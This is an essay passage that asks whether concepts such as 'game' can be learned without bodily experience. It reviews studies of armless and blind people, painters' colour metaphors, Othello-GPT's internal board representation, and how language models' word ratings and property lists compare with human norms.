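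*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. "Despite some variability", the participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza later changed their minds about part of this. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they compared eight people born without arms, including the original five, with 27 people who had typical limbs. Everyone watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing golf or shooting a basketball. The clips started at a third of a second and got longer until the participant could name the action. The participants born without arms did not need longer clips than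 the others.

A harder test showed the actor only as twelve dots of light at the joints. The seven participants who had legs named a median of 18 out of 20 actions that depended on the legs and 10 out of 20 that depended on the arms. The comparison group's medians were 17 for leg actions and 14 for arm actions. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds. When the arm actions were shown as ordinary video, the group born without arms named almost all of them correctly, though one woman did not recognize golf.

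Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that simulation is a backup that helps when an action is hard to make out, much as lip-reading helps in a noisy room. This is more believable than either extreme. If they are right and the backup matters outside the laboratory, a machine without a body should cope well with a clear view of a familiar sport and less well with a few blurred frames of an unfamiliar one.

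Recognising a throw differs from having the concept of throwing, but the two researchers had also tested something closer to concepts. In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019) studied a man and a woman born with severely reduced arms. The man writes and types with his feet but has never managed to use a hammer or a saw. The woman drives a car but cannot use a shovel. They and 20 other people read French verbs and decided as quickly as possible whether each named a concrete action or an abstract one, such as hoping.

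The researchers gave each person a score *E* = *t*/*p* for each type of verb, where *t* is the average time for correct answers and *p* is the proportion of correct answers. A low score means quick and accurate answers. If doing an action enriches the concept, the man should have an unusually large advantage on verbs like "write" over verbs like "hammer", compared with people who have done both. He had no such advantage, and neither did the woman on her own two sets of verbs.

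Two people are too few to support Vannuscorps and Caramazza's strong conclusion that motor experience is at most an unimportant part of action concepts. The researchers estimated that 64% of the population would show a larger advantage than the man did, with a 95% interval of 27% to 92%. For the woman, the interval was 4% to 75%. The task was also easy, since a person can know that shovelling is done with the body while knowing almost nothing else about it. The study does give some evidence against the claim that people understand an action word by reliving the action. If they did, even this judgment should have been harder for verbs that the participants had never acted out.

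These participants had seen other people throw balls and use hammers all their lives. Researchers have to study people who have never seen anything to find out what someone can learn from language without watching others.

### People born blind

John Locke thought that a person born blind might pick up facts about colour, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would not understand colour. He told a story about a studious blind man who announced that he knew what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

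Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults born blind with two sighted groups, of 20 and 35 people. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a smaller disagreement. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

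Kim and colleagues argue that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from other things they know, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can guess that it has fur and is shaped rather like a bird. The surprising result for colour fits this explanation. Sighted people found colour easiest to put into words, so blind people should have known it best if they had learned about animals by memorising descriptions. Marina Bedny, one of the researchers, says in Medical Xpress' *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (2019) that people in cities have no practical need to know about lions, but lions are part of the culture, and blind people infer what they look like from what others say.

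Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested Locke's claim more directly in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, while two cars might well differ, and they gave similar explanations. Barratt, who wrote up the study for the British Psychological Society, notes that blind people could make such inferences about completely new objects from their category alone.

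This is nearly the reverse of what Locke predicted. He expected a blind man to know the facts about colour without understanding them, but the blind participants knew the facts less reliably and still understood why a stop sign needs a fixed colour when a car does not. They weren't just repeating what sighted people say, because they could also reason about objects that the experimenters had just made up, which they could not have heard about before. They could explain, infer and judge new cases, which are among the abilities that make up having a concept.

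Language also seems to pass on associations that hardly anyone would think to teach. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age do too, but less strongly. The weaker effect suggests that seeing adds something, though the association can form without it.

Other studies have found differences that a quiz about facts would miss. In *Haptic Compensation*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Evidently, someone can know that a lemon is yellow without finding its colour a natural reason to put it with a banana. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people did.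 They also made relatively fewer gestures for animals and for objects that people do not handle, but not for objects that people handle.

Some of these differences may not be deficits. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people agreed least when they judged how similar two birds were. But sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on what animals look like, while experts and people who live closer to nature pay more attention to behavior and habitat. It is an open question whether blind and sighted ornithologists would disagree as much. Similarly, someone who learned about games from books might group them by their rules, while a player might group them by how tiring they are, and both groupings would be sensible.

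A blind participant who can explain why stop signs are all one colour has most of what people normally expect from someone who has a concept, even though no one thinks she knows what red looks like. Shea's distinction fits her case well, because she has the concept of red but lacks some of the images that usually come with it.

### Painters and colour metaphors

Blind people have no visual experience of colour, and painters have more than most. *Statistical or Embodied?*, a 2025 study in the journal *Cognitive Science*, drew on such differences by surveying colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults, painters who regularly work with pigments, and ChatGPT, according to the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*. Lisa Aziz-Zadeh led the project with researchers from several universities and from industry, according to USC Chan, a division of the University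 of Southern California.

Participants first matched colours to words that have no agreed colour, such as the number three, anger and the made-up word "gricker" (Stanford University, 2025). They then interpreted colour metaphors, including familiar ones such as being green with envy and some new ones.

Colour-blind and colour-seeing adults gave very similar answers. ChatGPT's colour associations were consistent from one occasion to the next but differed considerably from people's. It often failed to answer coherently when asked to reverse its associations or explain a new metaphor in context. Painters were more likely than any other group to make sense of new metaphors by drawing on bodily experience of colour.

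Of these studies, this one is the most relevant to games, because painting relates to colour roughly as playing relates to games. Ordinary adults have looked at colours all their lives, as a fan has watched hockey, but painters also mix colours and correct their mistakes. A painter who has seen a little black turn yellow paint green may more readily explain what someone means by calling a remark "a drop of black in a yellow afternoon". If this kind of practice helps people understand new metaphors, playing may also help them recognise new examples of games.

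The painters' advantage is real evidence for the argument from experience, but it could have other explanations. People who take up painting were probably more interested in colour to begin with, and painters read and talk about colour more than most people do. A new metaphor also has no correct meaning to check an answer against. The researchers found that painters reasoned from experience more often, but this doesn't mean that everyone else got the metaphors wrong.

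We learn less from the colour-blind group than from people born blind, because most colour-blind people see many colours and confuse only some of them. The study acknowledges that their experience of colour is limited but still embodied. It included ChatGPT as a cleaner test of what language alone can teach, and ChatGPT's failures suggest that language had not taught it enough. But newer models have since replaced the one tested, and one system's mistakes cannot show what text does or does not contain. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues report in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* that language models can estimate which colours people connect with a word. Both results may be right, since predicting which colours most people would connect with "justice" is a different task from explaining a new metaphor.

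### What these people have that an AI lacks

Everyone in these studies had a body and feelings, and had presumably played something. The hockey fan had never played hockey, but he must have played other games as a boy, and he knows what it's like to want his side to win. The man who cannot use a hammer has skilled feet. People born blind can feel that a dog and a goldfish have different skins, which gives them some idea of how colours might differ. They could all use a great deal of other experience to work out what they were missing.

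Blind people also learn through conversation, which a model in training does not. They ask questions, and other people notice and correct their misunderstandings. Bender and Koller could accept every result about blindness and still deny that anyone can learn meaning from text alone, because conversation supplies more than text.

A model has a large advantage over blind people because it trains on far more text than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime. It will hardly ever get the colour of a banana wrong, whereas blind adults quite often gave an answer other than yellow. Because of this difference, a model may not be learning about colour the way blind people do, and their success at reasoning about new objects does not guarantee that it will succeed too.

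The studies of blindness nevertheless count against the argument from lived experience. Colour is a much more sensory concept than game, so if people can learn how colours work without seeing one, it would be strange if nobody could learn how games work without playing one. A woman who had never played a game, but had grown up among people who did, would surely know a good deal about games.

Someone born blind who has never played hockey would still know what it is to want something and fail to get it. The fact that people can do without playing hockey, without arms or without sight doesn't show that a learner could do without all of these and without feelings too. Someone solving a crossword can often work out a missing word from the words that cross it, but this doesn't mean she could fill in an empty grid. A language model doesn't start with quite so little, because it has the descriptions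 that millions of people wrote of their own experience. Psychologists can't test on people whether those descriptions can make up for all the missing experience at once, because nobody lacks all of it.

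## Othello-GPT: a model trained only on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data included no boards, rules or English text, so it had neither the experience people rely on nor their written descriptions of the game.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change to that colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

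### The task

Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence and each move as a word. The vocabulary had 60 words, one for every square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs when the game starts. The network had the same general design as a language model, with eight layers, and began with random weights. It was trained to predict the next move from the moves so far, and it was not given any information about which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4.

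One version trained on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. Another trained on games drawn from the roughly 140,000 on championship sites, played by people who presumably wanted to win.

A short example shows why this task is hard without a board. Suppose a game opens C5, C6, D6, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. The table shows how nine squares in the middle of the board change (B is black, W is white, and a dash is empty).

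| | C4 | C5 | C6 | D4 | D5 | D6 | E4 | E5 | E6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | B | W | – | W | B | – |
| Black plays C5 | – | B | – | B | B | – | W | B | – |
| White plays C6 | – | B | W | B | W | – | W | B | – |
| Black plays D6 | – | B | W | B | B | B | W | B | – |

The disc on D5 changes colour with every move, although D5 is neither in the list nor in the network's vocabulary. White now has two legal moves, C4 and E6. Someone who thought D5 was still white would wrongly count B5, D3, D7 and F5 as legal too. A network could memorise which moves are legal after three moves, but there are far too many possible games for it to do the same after thirty.

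Li and colleagues checked whether the network's top prediction was a legal move in games it had not been trained on. The prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%. This rules out simple recall of move lists, though the copy's training games may have reached some of the same positions by other routes. For instance, the moves D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board as the example above.

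### Reading the board and changing it

A network could predict legal moves without representing the board in any recognisable way, so Li and colleagues tested for a board representation using probes, small classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. The best ones were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

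*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the game you are playing. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's representation of the board to see whether its predictions would change accordingly.

They picked one disc and adjusted the network's activity until the probe reported the opposite colour. If *x* is the activity in a layer and *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, each adjustment was

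*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *α* sets the size of the step. They made the change in a middle layer and again in each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the old board. In the example above, turning D5 back to white should make the network predict B5, D3, D7 and F5 too.

They tried this on 1,000 positions and counted the network's errors, meaning the illegal moves it predicted plus the legal moves it missed, according to the altered board. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the adjustment to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network cannot have encountered those boards in training. It strongly suggests that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

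Li and colleagues needed fairly complex probes because simpler ones, which only take weighted sums, got more than 20% of squares wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network stores a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white, the labels the simple probes had used. When they switched to player and opponent labels, the simple probes' accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% in the best layer. They could also change a disc just by adding a fixed direction to the activity in each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors.

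This way of storing the board makes sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once discs count as "mine" and "yours". But the researchers chose those words, which make the network sound more like a player than it is. It predicts the moves of both sides, so "mine" and "yours" switch colours each turn.

### Rules of thumb

Nanda and colleagues later found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board can be read. By then most squares are full, so the network may only need information about which squares are empty and what surrounds them. But changing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both this shortcut and the full board.

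A 2024 project traced more of the computation and concluded that the network probably works out the board from many separate rules of thumb, each covering a few squares. For example, when someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule makes the network more likely to assign B4, C4 and D4 to that player. Sometimes this is wrong, and later layers correct it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites this work to support the claim that such models rely on heuristics instead of a coherent model of the world.

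I don't think the rules of thumb are much evidence against the claim that the network represents the board, because it uses them to work out the board. A person would replay the game move by move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this type would need about 60 layers to do that, and this one has eight. It has to process the whole list at once, and many small checks are a natural way to do so. These checks might also explain why it occasionally makes an illegal move, which an ordinary Othello program never would.

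### How much of the board?

Vafa and colleagues have a stronger objection, about how a model uses the board when it learns something new. They further trained Othello networks on small artificial tasks in which each board was randomly labeled 0 or 1. Then they looked at the networks' answers for games outside the small training set. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board, even though there is no correct answer.

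Let *φ*(*x*) be the board that a list of moves *x* produces, and *m*(*x*) the network's answer after the extra training. The researchers measured two quantities over many such tasks:

respecting the board = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′))

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x*′))

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks. Training on Othello had not made the network any more likely to rely on the board, and it had made the network worse at telling boards apart.

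Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. The opening moves C5 and D6 produce different boards, but White's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6 in both cases. A network that only has to predict the next move can treat these boards alike without becoming less accurate. The difference can matter one turn later, but by then the network can work out the position again from the full list of moves. In support, Vafa and colleagues found that all the networks they tested were more likely to confuse two boards if the legal moves were the same. When they trained networks to write out the full board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves.

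This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. Li and colleagues showed that the network uses a board to predict moves, and Vafa and colleagues showed that it makes poor use of the board when it learns a different task. A person who knew Othello would do better, because if you asked her which player had more discs along the edges, she would look at the board she already had in mind.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, offer some evidence about why a network might keep only part of the board. They repeated the experiments on standard Othello and then simplified the rules. They scored each edit to the represented board from −1, if the predictions still fitted the old board, to +1, if they fitted the new one. For standard Othello, the simple method of editing scored +0.82. In one variant, discs never turn over, so every game fills the board in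 the same checkerboard pattern. A probe could read this board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but editing it had almost no effect (−0.95). A network doesn't need to store a square's colour separately if that square always has the same colour.

Brodjian and colleagues think that networks keep whatever summary of the past is enough for prediction, and that the full rules of Othello happen to require something close to the whole board. Their results fit this only roughly, because most attempts to edit the board also failed in another variant in which discs are never turned over, even though the legal moves there do depend on the colours. Still, their explanation would account for both the original success and the failures that Vafa and colleagues found, and it is a good reason not to assume that a network trained on some other activity would learn its full structure.

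### Other networks and other rules

The basic finding holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on only 2,000 games, they made illegal moves between about a third and three quarters of the time. Even the fully trained models' error rates rose to roughly 3% to 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row.

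Previous training on ordinary text usually didn't help and often made the models perform worse. It raised GPT-2's error rate on championship games from 5.6% to 13.6%. The models could not apply whatever they had learned about games from reading to a list of squares.

Yuan and Søgaard also showed that one network's internal activity maps closely onto another's, and they present this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claims about learning from form alone. It is a partial counterexample, because the networks learned from form alone how the squares and discs are related, which is more than surface statistics. But a program that picks moves at random has no intentions, and Bender and Koller defined meaning in terms of what a speaker intends.

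In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once. In one pair, the second game turns over only the outermost two trapped discs in a line, so the same list of moves can leave different boards. The network used one shared board representation, with differences where the rules conflict, and kept track of which game was probably in progress. When a list was legal in both games, Chawla and colleagues could push the network towards either. Of the probability it gave to moves legal in only one game, standard Othello's share was 48% at first, and they could raise it to 68% or lower it to 1%.

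In another experiment, the second game was standard Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The network's representations of the two versions were the same apart from a rotation. So the network had learned the pattern of relations between squares, whatever their names.

### Rules without a game

The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the original experiment as evidence that language models build models of the world and, to some extent, understand it. Wu (2026) examines his claim in *Map Users and Mapmakers* and distinguishes using a representation from being able to acquire one. Someone can find every route on a map of one city and still be unable to draw a map of another. Similarly, Othello-GPT's success with Othello does not show that the finished network could learn a different game from examples, because its representation of Othello was produced by a training procedure that used 20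 million games.

Wu's distinction leaves out what seems to me the main limitation, which is that nothing in the training data marks Othello as a game. The same lists could record a factory machine dyeing tiles, or a code in which each symbol restricts the next. Othello-GPT would learn the same thing in each case, because it learns only the pattern in the lists.

Othello-GPT hasn't learned that Othello has rules, in the sense that players have them. The lists it was trained on contain no illegal moves and no record of anyone objecting to one. The network can learn that some moves never happen, but not that players aren't allowed to make them. Wittgenstein thought that an observer could tell mistakes from correct play by how the players behave. Othello-GPT shows that a learner can work out which moves are legal without seeing any of that behaviour. But if a player cheated by quietly turning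 over an extra disc, the network would treat this as an unlikely move.

The random games don't contain the aim of Othello either. The program that generates them picks legal moves at random, whether or not they help it win, and the lists don't record who won. Suits's definition requires a goal, and a learner couldn't find one in these lists. The championship games are different, because people who want to win choose different moves from people who don't. Li and colleagues mapped which squares influenced each prediction. In the version trained on random games, these were mostly the squares that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as they do to an expert player. So records of real play contain some evidence of what the players were trying to achieve, and a learner might work out the goal from enough of them. But records of stock trades also contain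 evidence of a goal. To learn that something is a game, a learner would also need evidence that people accept the rules for the sake of the activity, and a list of moves provides hardly any.

Othello-GPT clearly has some of the ability to take part, the fourth of the five abilities that make up having the concept, since it makes legal moves and the championship version makes fairly sensible ones. It can also handle positions that weren't in its training data, including impossible ones, but they are all Othello positions. It can't tell a chess match from a fire drill or judge whether an unfamiliar activity is a game, because it was trained only on Othello. It can't explain why cheating spoils a match, and the experiments provide no evidence about whether it knows what playing is like.

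Much of what it lacks is easy to find in the match reports and reviews that language models train on.

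## How models and people describe abstract words

Psychologists commonly use two tasks to find out what people associate with a word, and researchers have now given both to language models. In a rating task, people score a word on named dimensions, such as how exciting it is or how much it involves the hands. In property listing, they write down whatever comes to mind, and coders sort the answers into categories. Recent models give ratings much like people's, but they list quite different properties. Whether one concludes that a model can learn a concept like leisure from text depends partly on how one interprets this difference.

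### Rating words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two public collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as valence (good or bad), arousal (how exciting it is) and concreteness. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including interoception (the sense of one's own internal state, such as hunger), and through the actions of five parts of the body.

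Xu and colleagues used seven of the Glasgow dimensions and called them non-sensorimotor, because the questions don't ask directly about perception or movement. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all from 2023. They gave the models almost the same instructions that people had received. But when they asked how much the model experienced something through a sense or a part of the body, it replied that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. The models were therefore predicting what people would say, and a good prediction doesn't show that a model knows what anything feels like.

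For each dimension, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings. This correlation is 1 if both put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for valence, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. It scored only 0.64 for arousal, but individual people agreed with one another about arousal even less than they agreed with GPT-4.

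Xu and colleagues therefore also compared single runs of each model with individual people. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no clear sign that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Type of dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

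Any error in the table probably makes the models look better than they are on the senses and movement. Only 105 pairs of people had rated enough of the same words for the sensory comparison, and 196 for the motor one, compared with more than 22,000 pairs for the other dimensions. With so few pairs, a real shortfall is easy to miss. *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models* (Hollander, 2025) also found that models struggled with the Lancaster ratings.

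The models did well on abstract words as well as concrete ones. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's median correlation across all dimensions was 0.56 for the more abstract half of the words and 0.65 for the more concrete half. The published version found no clear overall effect of concreteness, and the models were still weaker on the sensory and motor dimensions after the researchers controlled for concreteness.

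Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor motor scores. People may seldom describe movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does. The first is plausible for games, since a tennis report usually gives the score but rarely describes how the winner moved each part of her body. Either way, a model that misjudges how much golf involves the torso has a poorer concept of golf, but its concept of a game may be no worse.

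### Do pictures help?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. In the earlier version of the study, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4 on how strongly people experience something through sight, and from 0.26 to 0.91 on how easy a thing is to imagine. It rose less for actions of the foot and leg, from 0.38 to 0.58.

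Xu and colleagues suspected that the images were responsible. They used the human ratings to measure how closely each dimension is related to vision, and found that the closely related dimensions had improved most. The relation to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models and 26% between the two Google models. Touch also improved, although GPT-4 was not trained on touch, perhaps because people can often guess how a thing feels by looking at it.

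But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and OpenAI has published little about them. Xu and colleagues accept that they could not isolate the effect of the images. More recent results, described below, suggest that a larger model can improve in the same way without images.

### Listing what comes to mind

In a rating task, researchers choose which qualities people consider. In *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018) studied what people mention without such prompts. They chose 300 abstract nouns from a German dictionary and later dropped four that turned out to be ambiguous or too concrete. Sixty German speakers at Ulm University took part, and ten of them described each word by writing down, as spontaneously as they could, about four properties, situations or associations.

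Two coders then sorted the answers. For "sympathy", they would count "hug" as a sensorimotor feature, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state or emotion, and "sun" as a verbal association. Verbal associations were words with a looser connection to the concept, as well as other abstract words, such as "karma". The coders agreed about 77% of the time.

On average, 33.7% of the properties were sensorimotor, 32.5% were internal states or emotions, 26.0% were verbal associations and 7.8% were social. The mix varied widely between words, and the sensorimotor share was 92% for one word and zero for another. People associated "fitness", "fight" and "performance" with movement, did so less for "humor" and "challenge", and gave mostly verbal associations for "theory" and "dignity". Since a game can be a fight, a performance or a challenge, people would probably describe "game" in several of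 these ways.

Harpaintner and colleagues argue that their results are hard to reconcile with the view that people store abstract concepts purely as words. That seems right about the properties people list, but the researchers add that such lists can't show how the brain stores a concept. Someone may write "hug" because she partly feels one, as grounded cognition suggests, or because she knows that sympathetic people hug, which a model could also have learned from text.

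### From a list to a score

Here is an invented example of how the scoring works. A student describes "leisure" as "lying on the grass", "swimming", "relief" and "weekend". A model lists "calm", "hobby", "work" and "holiday". A coder might sort them like this:

| Invented answers for "leisure" | Sensorimotor | Internal state | Social | Verbal association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
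| Model | 0 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Researchers average the shares over all the people who described the word, and over repeated runs of the model. This gives a human share *h*(*w*, *c*) and a model share *m*(*w*, *c*) for each word *w* and category *c*. For each category, they calculate

*r*(*c*) = the correlation between *h*(*w*, *c*) and *m*(*w*, *c*) across all words *w*,

and the overall score, mean *r*, is the average of the four correlations.

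A correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the numbers. Suppose internal states made up 60%, 40% and 20% of people's answers for three words, and 30%, 20% and 10% of a model's. The model's percentages would be half as large, but *r* would still be 1. A low mean *r* is a sign that internal states are common for different words in the model's answers than in people's.

### Twenty-one models take the test

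In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave this test to 21 models, using English translations of 293 of the German words. Each model listed four properties per word, ten times. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, coded the responses.

All the models gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than the students. Their overall shares of sensorimotor and social properties were closer to the students', but they often gave these properties to different words. The best mean *r* was about 0.37, while the researchers estimated that a second panel of people would have scored about 0.97. The models resembled one another more than they resembled the students.

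Larger models did not consistently score higher. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest score, 0.375, but Qwen3 8B scored almost as high with about a ninth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.270 with 4 billion parameters, 0.292 with 12 billion, and 0.196 with 27 billion, which was the lowest score of any model.

A second experiment repeated a 2024 study by Kelly and colleagues, with different categories and 236 abstract words, half of them about emotion. Its instructions describe the task as a game in which you give clues to help a partner guess a word. The best model's mean *r* was 0.33 in the main text and 0.36 in the appendix, compared with 0.91 for humans.

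Chlapanis and colleagues also tested models on concrete words from the second study, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.53. They take the higher scores as evidence that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. But people would have scored above 0.9 on the concrete words too, so even the best model fell far short. If a score of 0.37 showed that a model lacked the concept of justice, a score of 0.53 should make us doubt whether it has the concepts of ordinary objects. Property listing seems more likely to measure something besides whether a model has the concept.

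### The same models rate words well

Chlapanis and colleagues then gave the models a rating task based on a 2017 study in which people rated 751 English nouns. For each noun, the models scored statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion" from 1 to 7. The ratings covered 14 dimensions relating to the senses, movement, feelings, morality, social life, space, quantity and time.

Here the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people. The paper gives the human ceiling as 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in the appendix. The model is clearly short of human agreement by the first figure and has practically reached it by the second. The appendix figure is easier to check because it averages the ceilings for the separate dimensions, which range from 0.62 for polarity (whether something is positive or negative) to 0.91 for visual form.

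The table compares some of the models on both tasks. The sensory score averages five dimensions, such as colour and sound, while self-motion is a single dimension.

| Model | Listing | Rating, all dimensions | Rating, sensory | Rating, self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.729 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.703 | 0.807 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 | 0.846 | 0.432 |
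| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.760 | 0.839 | 0.583 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.755 | 0.868 | 0.393 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 | 0.883 | 0.119 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.270 | 0.297 | −0.086 | 0.491 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.292 | 0.559 | 0.326 | 0.693 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.614 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and the smallest Gemma model scored about the same at listing, but Opus was far better at rating. The listing score therefore probably doesn't measure how much a model knows about perception and feeling.

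The rating task may be easier because its nouns range from concrete to abstract, so a model can do fairly well on colour or touch just by giving high scores to physical things and low scores to ideas. This shortcut doesn't work on Harpaintner's words, which are all abstract. The choice of words probably explains some of the gap between 0.76 and 0.37, but it can't explain why Opus and the small Gemma model differ on one task and not the other.

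### Senses and movement in newer models

The sensory scores look clearly better than those of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, none of which matched people on all the senses, but the results are not directly comparable because the words, questions and type of correlation differ. Sensory scores also rose steeply with size within families of models that took the same test. Gemma 3's score rose from −0.086 at 4 billion parameters to 0.704 at 27 billion, and Llama 3.1's rose from −0.161 at 8 billion to 0.729 at 70 billion. The scores for feelings and social life changed much less with size.

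Llama 3.1 was trained only on text, so images can't explain its improvement. Qwen3 8B, also a text model, scored 0.807 on the senses, while Qwen3-VL 8B, the version of the same size that also takes images, scored 0.300. The two versions differ in other ways, so these scores don't show that images did harm. But a model evidently doesn't need images to predict how people relate words to the senses. The improvement that Xu and colleagues saw between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have come largely from size.

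The models may have memorised some of the answers, because the human ratings are public. Lancaster University, for example, lets anyone search its norms online. But the 2017 study's ratings for movement are as public as its ratings for colour, so memorisation should have improved the models' answers on both.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.883 on the senses but only 0.119 on self-motion, and a smaller Gemini model scored slightly below zero on self-motion. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Xu and colleagues had also found movement to be the weakest area. But Gemma 3 12B, which has no body either, scored 0.693, higher than any of the larger models, so the low scores aren't good evidence that concepts depend on having a body. Whatever Gemma used to predict the human ratings must have been in its training data. Perhaps the larger models interpret the statement about self-motion differently,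 for instance as a question about whether the thing moves by itself.

### Features inside Gemma

A model might have learned more than its answers show, so Chlapanis and colleagues examined the internal activity of the two smaller Gemma models. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break this activity down into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw activity.

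First the researchers collected 426 nouns that people strongly associate with the senses, internal states or social life, or that are very abstract. They had another model write ten sentences ending in each noun, removed the noun, and recorded which of Gemma's features were active just before the missing noun. A feature became a candidate if it was active for at least five nouns of one kind. Then they asked Gemma to list properties of the nouns in the rating task, and checked whether each candidate's activity rose and fell with the human ratings.

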